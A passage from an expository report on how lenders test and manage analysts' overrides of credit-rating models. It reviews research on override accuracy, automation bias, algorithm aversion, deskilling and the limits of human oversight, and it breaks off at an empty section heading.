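A more informative test compares how well the model's PD and the analysts' PD fit the outcome. Suppose the model gave 200 companies a PD of 4 per cent and analysts upgraded them to a grade with a PD of 2 per cent. Four defaults would be 3.6 times as likely under the analysts' PD as under the model's. Five would be 1.7 times as likely, and six would be slightly more likely under the model's PD. After five similar years, with 20 defaults among 1,000 upgrades, the outcome would be more than 500 times as likely under the analysts' PD. A lender therefore has to combine several years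 of overrides before it can learn much from them.

Testing each analyst separately makes the problem worse, because the lender then runs many tests. If it tests 40 equally good analysts at the usual 5 per cent significance level, about two of them will seem unusually good or bad by chance.

A lender can find out sooner whether overrides improve ratings by watching how ratings later change. *Credit Ratings, Private Information, and Bank Monitoring Ability* (Nakamura and Roszbach, 2016) applies this approach to two large Swedish banks. If a bank knows things about its borrowers that a public credit bureau doesn't, the bank's ratings should predict later changes in the bureau's ratings. They did at both banks, and the banks' private information was greatest for large loans.

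The same idea applies to overrides. Suppose analysts lower 100 companies by two notches. If the model ratings of these companies then fall by an average of one notch when new accounts arrive, while those of similar companies stay the same, the analysts probably knew something that the model ratings did not yet reflect. This test does not require any defaults. For a model trained on agency grades, though, it shows only that the analysts anticipated what an agency would think of the new accounts.

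Nakamura and Roszbach also tested the reverse, whether the bureau's ratings help to predict changes in a bank's own ratings. A bank can see the bureau's ratings, so they should not help if it already uses them fully. But they did help, especially for small loans. The banks' grades may have been too coarse to hold all the information, or loan officers may have trusted their private information too much. An overconfident officer moves a rating too far, and it later drifts back. The researchers found some signs of overconfidence but call the evidence tentative. A lender can check for it by looking for overrides that analysts partly reverse a year later without citing a new fact.

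### Outcomes that an override hides or changes

When an override stops a loan, the lender never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Suppose it lends only to companies rated BB or better, and analysts downgrade 40 applicants from BB to B. The lender refuses them all, so its default data can't show whether any of the downgrades were unjustified. Applicants whom analysts upgrade from B to BB do get loans, and some of them default, so the lender's records will show the cost of bad upgrades.

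The problem is smaller for existing borrowers, whose loans usually stay on the books after a downgrade. But the lender's response to the downgrade can still affect whether the borrower fails. If the lender raises the interest rate, the extra interest may cause a weak company to fail, and the downgrade will look justified. If the lender instead watches the company closely and persuades it to sell a subsidiary in time, the company survives and the downgrade looks like a mistake.

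A credit register can show what happened to refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere, but they are not typical of everyone the lender refused, because another lender accepted them. The lender could also make small loans to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, and treat any losses as the cost of the information.

A randomized trial of overrides would give stronger evidence. When the analyst's grade and the model's differ by a notch or two and no known fact settles which is right, the lender could pick one of the two at random as the final grade. It would then compare profits and losses between the two groups, counting a refused loan as zero. The trial should exclude cases like the engineering company that must pay €500 million by September, since ignoring that fact would be reckless. A bank that uses its ratings to calculate capital should discuss such a trial with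 its supervisor first.

### When final ratings become training data

Developers often want to use final ratings as labels, because a lender has thousands of them and few defaults. A model trained this way learns the analysts' habits, good or bad. Suppose analysts lower every shipping company by one notch because they remember a terrible year. After retraining, the model proposes BB+ where it used to propose BBB-. Analysts who still take off a notch now record BB, and the next model will learn that too.

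One-off facts cause a different distortion. The engineering company had excellent accounts, but its final rating was BB because of a court judgment. The model has no input for lawsuits, so if the developers use this case as a training example, the model will learn that companies with excellent accounts can be BB. Reason codes let the developers find such cases and leave them out.

*Managers Versus Machines* (Harding and Vasconcelos, 2022) shows how closely an algorithm can imitate the people who set final ratings. The study covers 37,449 rating events for 4,414 customers of a large US commercial bank between 2010 and 2018. A scorecard first rated each loan from 1 (safest) to 15 (riskiest), and a manager then set the final rating. By the paper's counts, managers changed 45 per cent of the ratings, moving 28 per cent to a riskier grade and 17 per cent to a safer one.

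A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, predicted the managers' exact rating in 95.9 per cent of cases. Its inputs were the scorecard rating, the company's financial figures, and the bank's answers to questions such as how well the company's management responds to trouble. Without the scorecard rating, it still reached 94.6 per cent.

Part of this success may come from the random forest recognising customers from its training data, much as Overes and van der Wel's network could recognise countries. The average customer appears more than eight times in the data, and some appear over 50 times. Harding and Vasconcelos used five-fold cross-validation, but they do not mention keeping all of a customer's ratings in the same fold.

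Harding and Vasconcelos suggest that the bank could process loans faster and more cheaply without the managers, with very similar results. The ratings may be similar, but that doesn't show they are good. The data include 359 defaults, but the researchers chose not to test either set of ratings against them, partly because the bank often renegotiates troubled loans in complicated ways. If the managers' changes made the scorecard's ratings worse, an algorithm that reproduces those changes would make them worse too.

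The study also shows how hard it is to judge individual managers. Harding and Vasconcelos compared the algorithm's errors across 328 managers and found significantly unusual errors for 14 of them at the 5 per cent level. They conclude that a small number of managers accounts for most of the deviations. But 328 tests at that level would produce about 16 such results by chance, so chance may explain all 14.

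The managers became easier to predict over time. When the researchers trained the algorithm on each year separately, its accuracy rose from 91.2 per cent in 2010 to 96.4 per cent in 2018. The scorecard may have improved, or the managers may have started to rely on it more, and the data can't show which. A lender whose analysts and model agree more each year faces the same uncertainty, and needs default data or blind assessments to resolve it.

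### An upper bound on the override rate

A lender can also check whether its analysts override too often. Tasche derives a limit on the override rate from the model's accuracy ratio. He assumes that the model's PDs are right on average, so analysts don't need overrides to correct its calibration. Each override should then correct a wrong rating, so the override rate should not exceed the share of wrong ratings.

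Nobody knows the right ratings, however. Tasche therefore compares the model with a perfect system, which would need only two grades, one for borrowers who will default and one for those who won't. He divides the model's scores into a "risky" and a "safe" group and counts the borrowers on the wrong side. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose the dividing line that minimises the expected cost of mistakes. Let *p* be the average PD. Tasche assumes that a missed default costs (1 − *p*) / *p* times as much as a false alarm, which is 49 times as much when *p* is 2 per cent. This is roughly right for a lender whose interest margin just covers its expected losses. With these costs, a borrower belongs in the risky group if its PD is above *p*.
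2. Assume that defaulters' scores and survivors' scores follow two normal distributions with different means and the same standard deviation. Let *d* be the distance between the means, measured in standard deviations. The dividing line then lies halfway between the means. The share of defaulters above it and the share of survivors below it are both Φ(−*d*/2), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. Tasche calls this share the natural error rate, ε.
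3. Express the accuracy ratio in terms of *d*. A randomly chosen survivor has a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulter with probability Φ(*d*/√2), so AR = 2Φ(*d*/√2) − 1.
4. Solve this for *d* and substitute the result into the natural error rate:

ε = Φ( −Φ⁻¹((AR + 1) / 2) / √2 )

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With an accuracy ratio (AR) of 0.7, (AR + 1) / 2 is 0.85 and Φ⁻¹(0.85) is 1.036. Dividing by √2 gives 0.733, and Φ(−0.733) is 23.2 per cent.

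Real ratings come in grades and need not follow normal distributions. Tasche therefore repeated the calculation for an artificial portfolio with 17 grades and got similar limits:

| Accuracy ratio | Normal distributions | 17 grades, average PD 1% | 17 grades, average PD 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31.7% | 31.9% | 29.1% |
| 0.7 | 23.2% | 20.6% | 26.0% |
| 0.9 | 12.2% | 11.8% | 13.1% |

The limit is very loose, because most of the "errors" included in it are borrowers that the model rated reasonably. Among 10,000 borrowers with an average PD of 1 per cent, a model with an accuracy ratio of 0.7 will put about 23 of the 100 defaulters in the safe group and about 2,300 of the 9,900 survivors in the risky group. But borrowers in the risky group have an average PD of only 3.2 per cent, so nearly all of them should survive even if their ratings are right. Tasche accepts that experts cannot identify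 most of the misclassified borrowers with reasonable certainty, so he offers the figure as an upper bound. A lender that overrides 15 per cent of this model's ratings is well within the limit but may still be overriding far too often.

The limit can also be too strict, because it counts only borrowers whom the model puts on the wrong side of the line between safe and risky, while the override rate includes every change of grade. An analyst who rightly moves a company from AA to AA- raises the override rate without correcting an error that the limit counts. The limit therefore suits lenders that reserve overrides for cases where the model may have confused a safe borrower with a risky one.

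The limit is also uncertain because the lender has to estimate the accuracy ratio. With 20 defaulters among 1,000 borrowers, an estimate of 0.7 has a margin of error of about ±0.2, so the limit could be from about 12 to 32 per cent.

At the bank that Harding and Vasconcelos studied, an override rate of 45 per cent would be within the limit only if the scorecard's accuracy ratio were below 0.2, which would make the scorecard nearly useless. If only changes of two grades or more count, the rate falls to 26 per cent, which is within the limit for any accuracy ratio up to about 0.65. The result depends mainly on how the bank treats one-grade changes, so it should decide whether to count them before it uses the limit.

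### Information that the model lacks

Studies of real lenders disagree about whether human judgement improves on a model. The Bank of Italy's analysts improved on its model, but Brown and colleagues doubted that loan officers' discretion helps. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) describes the earlier research as mixed, citing one study in which discretion helped to predict defaults and another in which loans approved at an officer's discretion performed no differently from others.

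Costello and colleagues ran an experiment with Credit2B, a company that sells credit scores. The 428 lenders in the study were suppliers that let business customers pay later. A neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. In November 2018, a random half of the lenders received an on-screen slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit. The others still saw a fixed recommendation. None of the lenders knew they were in an experiment.

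Lenders with the slider had an 18 per cent larger increase in deviation from the recommendations than the control group. They didn't lend more in total, but shifted credit from some customers to others. Over the next two months, they also had a 13 per cent larger reduction in late payments.

The whole improvement seems to have come from private companies with no account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones that used social media. This is consistent with people helping mainly where the model has little information. For example, a supplier may know from weekly phone calls that a small customer always pays in the end, which isn't recorded in any database.

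The experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of past loans, but it has several limits. Two months is short, and a payment up to 30 days late is much less serious than a default. The researchers did not register their subgroups in advance, although they chose them based on earlier theory. Lenders without the slider could often deviate from the recommendation too, so the experiment compares more discretion with less, rather than human decisions with a machine's. The paper discloses that Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

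Research on overrides of company ratings has found similar results. Filomeni, Bose and colleagues modelled how long 437 unlisted European companies survived after getting a loan (*Can market information outperform hard and soft information in predicting corporate defaults?*, 2023). Loan officers at the bank could add judgement through a compulsory questionnaire or an override, which head office monitored closely. Upgrades predicted a lower risk of default.

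Costello and colleagues likewise found that lenders with the slider made larger changes when they raised a limit than when they lowered one. If good news about a borrower is the information that models most often lack, a rule that allows only downgrades prevents the most useful overrides. But neither study settles this. Filomeni and colleagues' data start when the bank pays out a loan, so they exclude applicants whom the bank refused after a downgrade.

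### Officers' incentives

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Its AI model analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. A loan officer then talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and decides. For each loan that officers approved in 2024, the researchers calculated the profit on the officer's terms and on the model's.

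On average, officers reduced profit by about 0.5 per cent of the amount lent. The median effect was close to zero, and officers improved on the model in 52 per cent of cases. The average hides large differences, and Chen and colleagues looked for what went with good and bad decisions:

| Circumstances | Link with the officer's contribution to profit, as a share of its standard deviation |
|---|---|
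| Officer's notes contain private information, such as family support or the reason for a lawsuit | 3.2% to 12.7% higher |
| Officer has a personal connection to the case, or is under pressure to meet a target | 9.3% to 15.5% lower |
| Application is complex | 10.0% to 20.5% lower |
| Officer is probably tired | 3.6% to 5.5% lower |

Decisions made late on a Friday were one sign of pressure, since officers may be trying to reach a weekly target then. On 1 July 2024, the company began explicitly counting the default rate of officers' recent loans in their evaluations. After that, private information added more value and personal connections did less damage, but complexity and tiredness did more damage, perhaps because officers had more to think about. These patterns come from past data, not an experiment, so other changes at the company could explain some of them.

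An officer may have a good commercial reason for giving a customer an inaccurate rating. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, lenders with the slider had worse payment results than the control group on customers for whom many suppliers competed. But their total orders grew much more, which suggests that they knowingly accepted more risk to win sales. That can be sensible business, but a lender should record it as a decision to take a risk and leave the rating unchanged. If an officer raises the rating from BB to BBB- to win the customer, everyone who later relies on that rating will underestimate the risk.

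Concern for a customer can have a similar effect. An officer who keeps a loyal customer at BBB- through a bad year protects it from a higher interest rate but adds no information about its risk. The title of Brown and colleagues' paper, *Information or insurance?*, refers to this distinction. Nakamura and Roszbach cite Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), who found that career concerns may also make loan officers' ratings too optimistic.

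AI scoring may reduce the protection that banks give to long-standing customers. Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and relationship lending*, compared Italian banks' lending in the year before and the year after the outbreak of Covid-19. Ruzzier (2025), discussing the paper at a conference, describes its subject as the insurance that a bank relationship provides in bad times. Banks' investment in AI for credit scoring reduced the effect of this insurance on companies' credit, investment and employment. The banks may have stopped being too generous to old customers, or they may have stopped using what they knew about them. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because it measures how much banks lent, not whether officers' ratings were right.

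Incentives can also make ratings too harsh. At the bank that Harding and Vasconcelos studied, the managers who set ratings were separate from the officers who sought new business, and the bank judged the managers by how much risk they took. The researchers think this explains why most changes were to a riskier grade. But a scorecard whose PDs are too low would produce the same pattern.

A before-and-after test misses officers who change the figures instead of the rating. Slides on *Rise of the Machines*, a study of car loans, cite Berg and colleagues (2013) on loan officers' incentives to manipulate hard information to get applications approved. Suppose a company needs a rating of BB. The officer values its stock at €2 million and the model gives BB-, so the officer enters €2.3 million and gets BB. The model and final ratings now match, so the lender's records show no override.

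To catch analysts who change the inputs until an application passes, the lender has to store every run of the model with its inputs. It can then compare the default rate of applications that only just passed after several runs with that of applications that passed by the same margin on the first run. Even honest changes can go unseen. Managers at the US bank could replace balance-sheet figures, such as property values, before the scorecard ran, and Harding and Vasconcelos could not observe how often they did so.

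### The model and the comparison

A weak or badly set model leaves more for people to correct. At the Chinese lender, the model had recommended refusing 61 per cent of the loans that officers approved. The company had let the model decide alone until mid-2023, but regulators capped interest rates, so it could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover losses on their loans. The model then refused so many applications that it held back the company's growth, and the company hired officers to review its recommendations. Many of these overrides may have resulted more from the company's wish to lend than from errors in the model's assessment of each borrower.

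How Chen and colleagues measured profit also affects their result. They included only loans that officers approved, so their measure leaves out the losses officers avoided by rejecting bad loans that the model would have approved, as well as the profit officers gave up by rejecting good loans.

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) makes a different comparison, between human underwriters and an algorithm when each decides alone. In a randomised experiment in car lending, the algorithm's loans earned 10.2 per cent higher profits and had 6.8 per cent lower default rates than the underwriters' loans. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The underwriters did worse on riskier and more complex loans, and where their own interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's.

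Chen and colleagues found that officers did worse on complex applications, even with the model's recommendation in front of them. This is awkward for lenders that automatically send their hardest cases to people. The paper cites Liu (2022), who found that loan officers use fewer of the available figures than a model does and give too much weight to the most striking ones. Complexity is a good reason for review if the case involves a fact that the model lacks, such as a dispute between the owners, but a poor one if the difficulty is in combining 40 ratios that the model already has.

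The instructions officers receive may also matter. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the lender encouraged them to evaluate AI recommendations critically. Two lenders with the same model and equally skilled officers could therefore get different results from their overrides.

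A lender should repeat its own test whenever it replaces the model. Suppose the old model had no data on late payments, and analysts improved its ratings by downgrading companies that were slow to pay their suppliers. If the new model includes those data, the same overrides will count late payment twice, and analysts with an excellent record will begin to make ratings worse.

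## Why reviewers miss model errors and add their own

A reviewer can confirm a wrong model rating or override a correct one. Researchers have traced both mistakes to a few causes, most of which are visible in a lender's records. Many of the experiments used members of the public or took place outside lending, so they are more reliable evidence of the kinds of mistakes analysts make than of how often they make them.

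### People with a model against the model alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. That shortfall was 0.27 when the task was to choose among fixed options, as it is when assigning a rating grade.

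The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people beat the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI beat people, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI. One team in the sample used the same procedure for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
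| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. If so, a lender should compare its analysts' performance with the model's on a given type of borrower, such as shipping companies, before assigning them those reviews. It can make this comparison using grades that analysts record before seeing the model rating.

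The 0.23 shortfall is a slightly harsh measure because the researchers identified whether people or AI performed better after seeing the results, and a lender often doesn't know this in advance. When the two are about equally good, choosing the better one afterwards also favours whichever had the luckier sample.

Later research has not changed the overall result. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and Almaatouq (2026) built a version of the meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear. They again found that people working with AI do better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two is better alone.

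### Laypeople with a loan model

The most detailed lending experiment is by Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). They trained a model on about 207,000 LendingClub loans and recruited 732 people online. Each person read descriptions of 40 borrowers and estimated the chance that each would default, in steps of 10 per cent. The score for one estimate was

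1 − (estimate − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. An estimate of 30 per cent for a borrower who repays therefore scores 0.91. Participants earned more for higher scores.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No model | 0.757 |
| The model's estimate and, after each case, the true outcome | 0.779 |
| The model's estimate | 0.802 |
| The model's estimate, after recording their own | 0.813 |
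| (Model alone) | 0.823 |

Participants did better with the model than without it, but never as well as the model alone. They also couldn't tell how well they were doing. Confident participants were not more accurate in any version, and in two versions of the loan task they were less accurate. Participants' opinions of the model's accuracy did not match its actual accuracy on the cases they saw.

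In the experiment, 26 per cent of the loans defaulted, so someone who ignored every description and entered 30 per cent each time would have scored 0.806, better than the average participant who saw the model's estimate. Much of the difference in the table may therefore come from people making estimates that were too extreme, rather than failing to spot particular bad loans.

The descriptions also gave participants the same seven facts that the model used. Participants had no annual report to check and no customer to call, so the experiment cannot show what an analyst with extra information would add.

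### Automation bias

Checking a model takes much more effort than accepting its answer, and when the model is usually right, people learn that they can skip the check. Green (2021) explains in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that this automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when an analyst accepts A- for a company with half its debt missing. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, as when an analyst never looks at a failing hotel company because the escalation trigger did not flag it.

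Green cites a study in which London police using live facial recognition judged the system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they actually were. Experience does not necessarily correct this. In The Parliament Magazine, researchers report an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after they were told how it worked and had used it repeatedly.

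A high confirmation rate doesn't reveal automation bias, because analysts should confirm most of a good model's ratings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares West Point with the general public, uses a better measure. Participants first identified something themselves, then saw AI advice that contradicted them, and the researchers counted how often they switched. Suppose later reviews at a lender find 40 wrong model ratings, and analysts had recorded the right grade in 25 of these cases before seeing the model's. If they then switched to the model's wrong grade in 10, the lender lost 10 of its 25 correct assessments by showing them the model's rating. The lender should also count the cases in which seeing the model's rating led an analyst to correct a mistake.

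This method misses errors of omission, a limitation that *What is Human in Judgment?* states for its own design. To find these errors, a lender needs to review a random sample of unflagged cases.

A model can also change decisions without changing anyone's opinion of the risk. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, ran an experiment with 2,140 laypeople, some of whom decided on government loans for home improvements. They separated each participant's estimate of the risk from the decision. Participants who saw a risk score were less willing to lend at every level of perceived risk, and this shift reduced the aid they gave by 8.3 per cent. The score had made risk more prominent than the loans' purpose of helping people on low incomes. A bank would see this effect as a rise in refusals among borrowers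 with the same final rating after loan officers begin to see PDs.

### Distrust after a visible error

People can also trust a model too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or a model's. Those who had watched the model perform, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than they were. One explanation is that people forgive their own errors but expect a machine to be nearly perfect.

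Credit models are especially likely to provoke this reaction because they predict probabilities. If a model gives a borrower a 30 per cent chance of default, the estimate can look wrong whether the borrower defaults or repays.

In Green and Chen's first experiment, when participants learned the outcome after each case, many began to give estimates of 0 or 100 per cent. In the loan task, estimates of zero risk became 2.8 times as common after the first case. In a parallel task about defendants awaiting trial, participants matched the model's estimate 43 per cent of the time on the first case and 26 per cent afterwards. They had learned to give answers that resembled the outcomes, which are always yes or no, instead of estimating probabilities.

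Algorithm aversion would appear in a lender's records as a rise in overrides after a well-known borrower with a good model rating defaults. The extra overrides are a bad sign if they concern companies that have nothing in common with the one that failed. If they all involve the same missing input, the analysts may have learned something useful.

### Accepting the model when it agrees

Some reviewers accept or reject a model's rating depending on what they already believed about the borrower. Someone who expects a shipping company to fail may accept a low rating at once but search for faults in a high one. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found this pattern among Dutch police officers, who trusted AI recommendations more when these confirmed their professional judgement.

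Green and Chen measured selective acceptance by how far a model's estimate moved people:

influence = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

An influence of 0 means that the person ignored the model, and 1 means that they adopted its answer. Where participants saw only the final result, the researchers used the average estimate of people without the model as the first estimate. In the task about defendants, when the model's risk estimate was higher than people's own, they moved toward it much more for black defendants (an influence of 0.50) than for white ones (0.12). The loan data did not record race, so the researchers could not make this comparison for borrowers.

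A lender that stores analysts' first grades can use the same formula. Suppose an analyst first gives a shipping company BB (6), the model's grade is BBB (9) and the analyst settles on BB+ (7). The analyst has moved one of the three notches towards the model's grade, so the model's influence is one-third. If its average influence on that analyst's grades for shipping companies is 0.2 when the model is more favourable and 0.8 when it is harsher, the lender should find out why the analyst follows the harsher grades more closely.

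The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory model. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people in Italy and Germany, about half from banking and half from human resources. They described the study in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* and published the full report as *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025).

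The borrowers were real people playing a game in which each received 100 units of money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay. The researchers trained a "generic" model that used gender and nationality to predict repayment, and a "fair" model that did not. Banking professionals then chose one borrower from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how much a borrower they had chosen had repaid. One group had no AI, one had the fair model and one had the generic model. The researchers told the group with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

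Participants followed the fair and generic models equally often. They somewhat favoured women without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair model, and favoured men with the generic model. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission team's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

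Yet participants made little use of either model. Even when a model rated one applicant clearly above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the model, and as a group they earned no more with AI than without it. A discriminatory model can therefore influence the people who are supposed to correct it even when they mostly ignore its advice.

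The experiment is weaker evidence of selective acceptance. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people followed the generic model more often when it matched their preferences. But they also found that the professionals' preferences affected their choices equally whether they had the fair model, the generic model or no model.

The study also tested more than oversight. Participants were asked to pick the borrower who would repay most, and the generic model was more accurate in the researchers' tests, so some may have noticed the discrimination and followed the advice anyway for the money. In later interviews, participants saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. A bank may well face the same problem if it pays staff for profitable loans and also expects them to correct the model's unfairness.

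### Rare errors and falling vigilance

Errors become harder to find as they become rarer. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the images did. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and become more willing to say that nothing is there.

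Checking a company's accounts is slower and more deliberate than scanning an image, so the effect on analysts may be smaller. But the experiment suggests that a better model could make its reviewers worse at catching errors. If a lender halves its model's error rate but its analysts then catch 40 per cent of the errors instead of 60, the number of wrong ratings they miss falls by only a quarter.

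Noticing a mistake may restore a reviewer's attention only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people worked with AI agents that carried out tasks for them, and some of the agents' work contained hidden defects. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and *Looks Fine to Me* treats this result as suggestive. Participants were also often highly confident after missing a defect, so asking analysts how sure they are will not show which cases need a second look.

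A long run of reviews without a correction is a warning sign that the analyst may be missing errors, but a shorter run can be chance. If 4 per cent of the ratings are wrong and the analyst catches 60 per cent of those, there is about a 9 per cent chance of no corrections in 100 reviews. For 200 reviews the chance is below 1 per cent, so after a run that long the lender should have someone else repeat a sample of the reviews.

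### Time pressure

An analyst can confirm a rating in a minute, but an override needs a fact, a source and a written reason, so time pressure tends to produce confirmations. It can instead lead to overrides when the model recommends refusal and the officer has a sales target. Such pressure was associated with less profitable decisions at the Chinese lender that Chen and colleagues studied.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants who detected a defect tended to spend longer on the task. This doesn't prove that more time would have helped the others, because someone who finds a defect then needs time to deal with it.

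A lender can check for time pressure by comparing similar cases by date and length of review. If analysts confirm 70 per cent of model ratings in the first three weeks of a month and 90 per cent in the last week, and the cases have similar gaps, the deadline is probably influencing the ratings.

### Loss of skill

When machines do the routine work, people are left to watch for the unexpected, which is the hardest part of the job, while they lose the skill to do it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed this out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), as summarised in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026). An analyst who once rated 200 ordinary companies a year knew what ordinary accounts looked like. One who sees only 30 disputed cases has less to compare them with.

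Some direct evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one of these growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. Because this was not an experiment, changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

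A lender may not notice the loss while its other checks work. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) describes this with a mathematical model. The probability of missing an error is

m = Φ(a − b√I), where I = I₀ + NK + G

- *b* is the size of the error, and *a* depends on how many false alarms the reviewer may raise. For a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, *a* is 1.645.
- *I* is the precision of all the evidence. It adds up basic evidence *I*₀, the person's skill *K* applied in *N* checks, and the contribution *G* of an automated checker.
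- Φ is the normal distribution function from Tasche's bound on overrides.

Suppose *b* and *I*₀ are 1, the analyst's skill contributes 4 and the automated checker contributes 11. These numbers are invented, and they give the following chances of missing an error:

| | Analyst has the skill | Analyst has lost it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated checker works | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Automated checker fails | 28% | 74% |

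The checker might be software that compares the model's debt figures with annual reports. While the software works, the analyst's loss of skill raises the share of missed errors by less than three percentage points, an increase few lenders would detect. When it fails, perhaps because companies change how they report debt, the analyst who should catch the errors misses three in four.

If analysts are losing their skill, the earliest sign will probably be that the grades they record before seeing the model rating move further each year from the results of later, thorough reviews. A lender can slow this loss by giving analysts some routine companies to rate from scratch, which the random sample of unflagged cases already does.

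### Green's case against oversight rules

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms and argues that such policies can do harm. If people cannot reliably correct an algorithm, requiring them to do so makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use. The requirement also moves the blame from the managers who chose the algorithm, and the company that sold it, to the employee who approved its output.

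One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, in sentencing. The Court required a written warning about the tool's weaknesses and relied on judges to use their discretion. Green objects that judges in several parts of the United States already override risk scores, often to detain people whose scores favored release, and often more harshly for black defendants. He argues that if the Court would not accept the score on its own, there is little evidence that adding a judge's discretion makes it acceptable.

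In a bank, blame could easily shift from the committee that approved a model to the analyst who reviewed its rating. A committee might approve a model with a known weakness on the condition that analysts review its ratings, then give them 20 minutes a case. If a company later fails, the record contains the analyst's name. The EU requirement to analyse override results for each responsible person increases this risk if nobody examines the committee's decision as closely.

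Green proposes that agencies explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the plan. ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, similarly recommends testing human oversight and not relying on it where it fails. A bank could apply the same rule by counting analyst review as a safeguard only after a trial on old cases shows that it catches errors.

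Green's argument is less convincing when a model lacks a decisive fact. He would add the missing factor to the algorithm or stop using the algorithm. But a developer can't add an input for every unusual event, and a court judgment that ruins one company is no reason to stop rating thousands of others with the model. His evidence also comes largely from criminal justice and laboratory experiments. He mentions an exception in which staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

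### When human review is worth having

The strongest argument for review is that people sometimes know things the model does not, as the studies of trade credit and loan officers found. In ambiguous cases, as in complex ones, a person is likely to help only if the difficulty comes from a fact that the model lacks. This is narrower than the common argument that people should decide ambiguous cases in general. HIIG, a German institute for research on the internet and society, considers human judgement indispensable for ambiguous loan applications.

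Review also works better when reviewers disagree with the model selectively. In Tian Lu's field experiment, loan evaluators worked with an accurate algorithm, and the improvement came from a small number of cases. Lu told ASU News that evaluators did best when they overrode recommendations whose stated reasons contradicted each other, while frequent disagreement made decisions worse. The experiment varied whether evaluators could see the algorithm's main reasons. Those who saw them disagreed about as often as those who didn't, but their overrides were more accurate. They wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones.

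Reviewers can more easily choose when to override a model if its confidence tends to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), participants worked with AI systems that were all right 66 per cent of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The better it did so, the more often a participant and the AI together did better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found no average benefit from showing confidence, perhaps because many of the systems they sampled gave confidence figures that were a poor guide to when the systems were wrong.

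Review has purposes besides accuracy. A borrower who believes a rating is wrong needs someone with the authority to change it, and a regulator needs someone who can explain it. Review at the borrower's request may also be more accurate than routine review, because the borrower often brings a new fact, such as proof that it repaid a loan. Green objects that review on request puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom don't know they can complain. A lender can reduce the burden by telling borrowers which figures it used and how to correct them.

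### What tests of the remedies show

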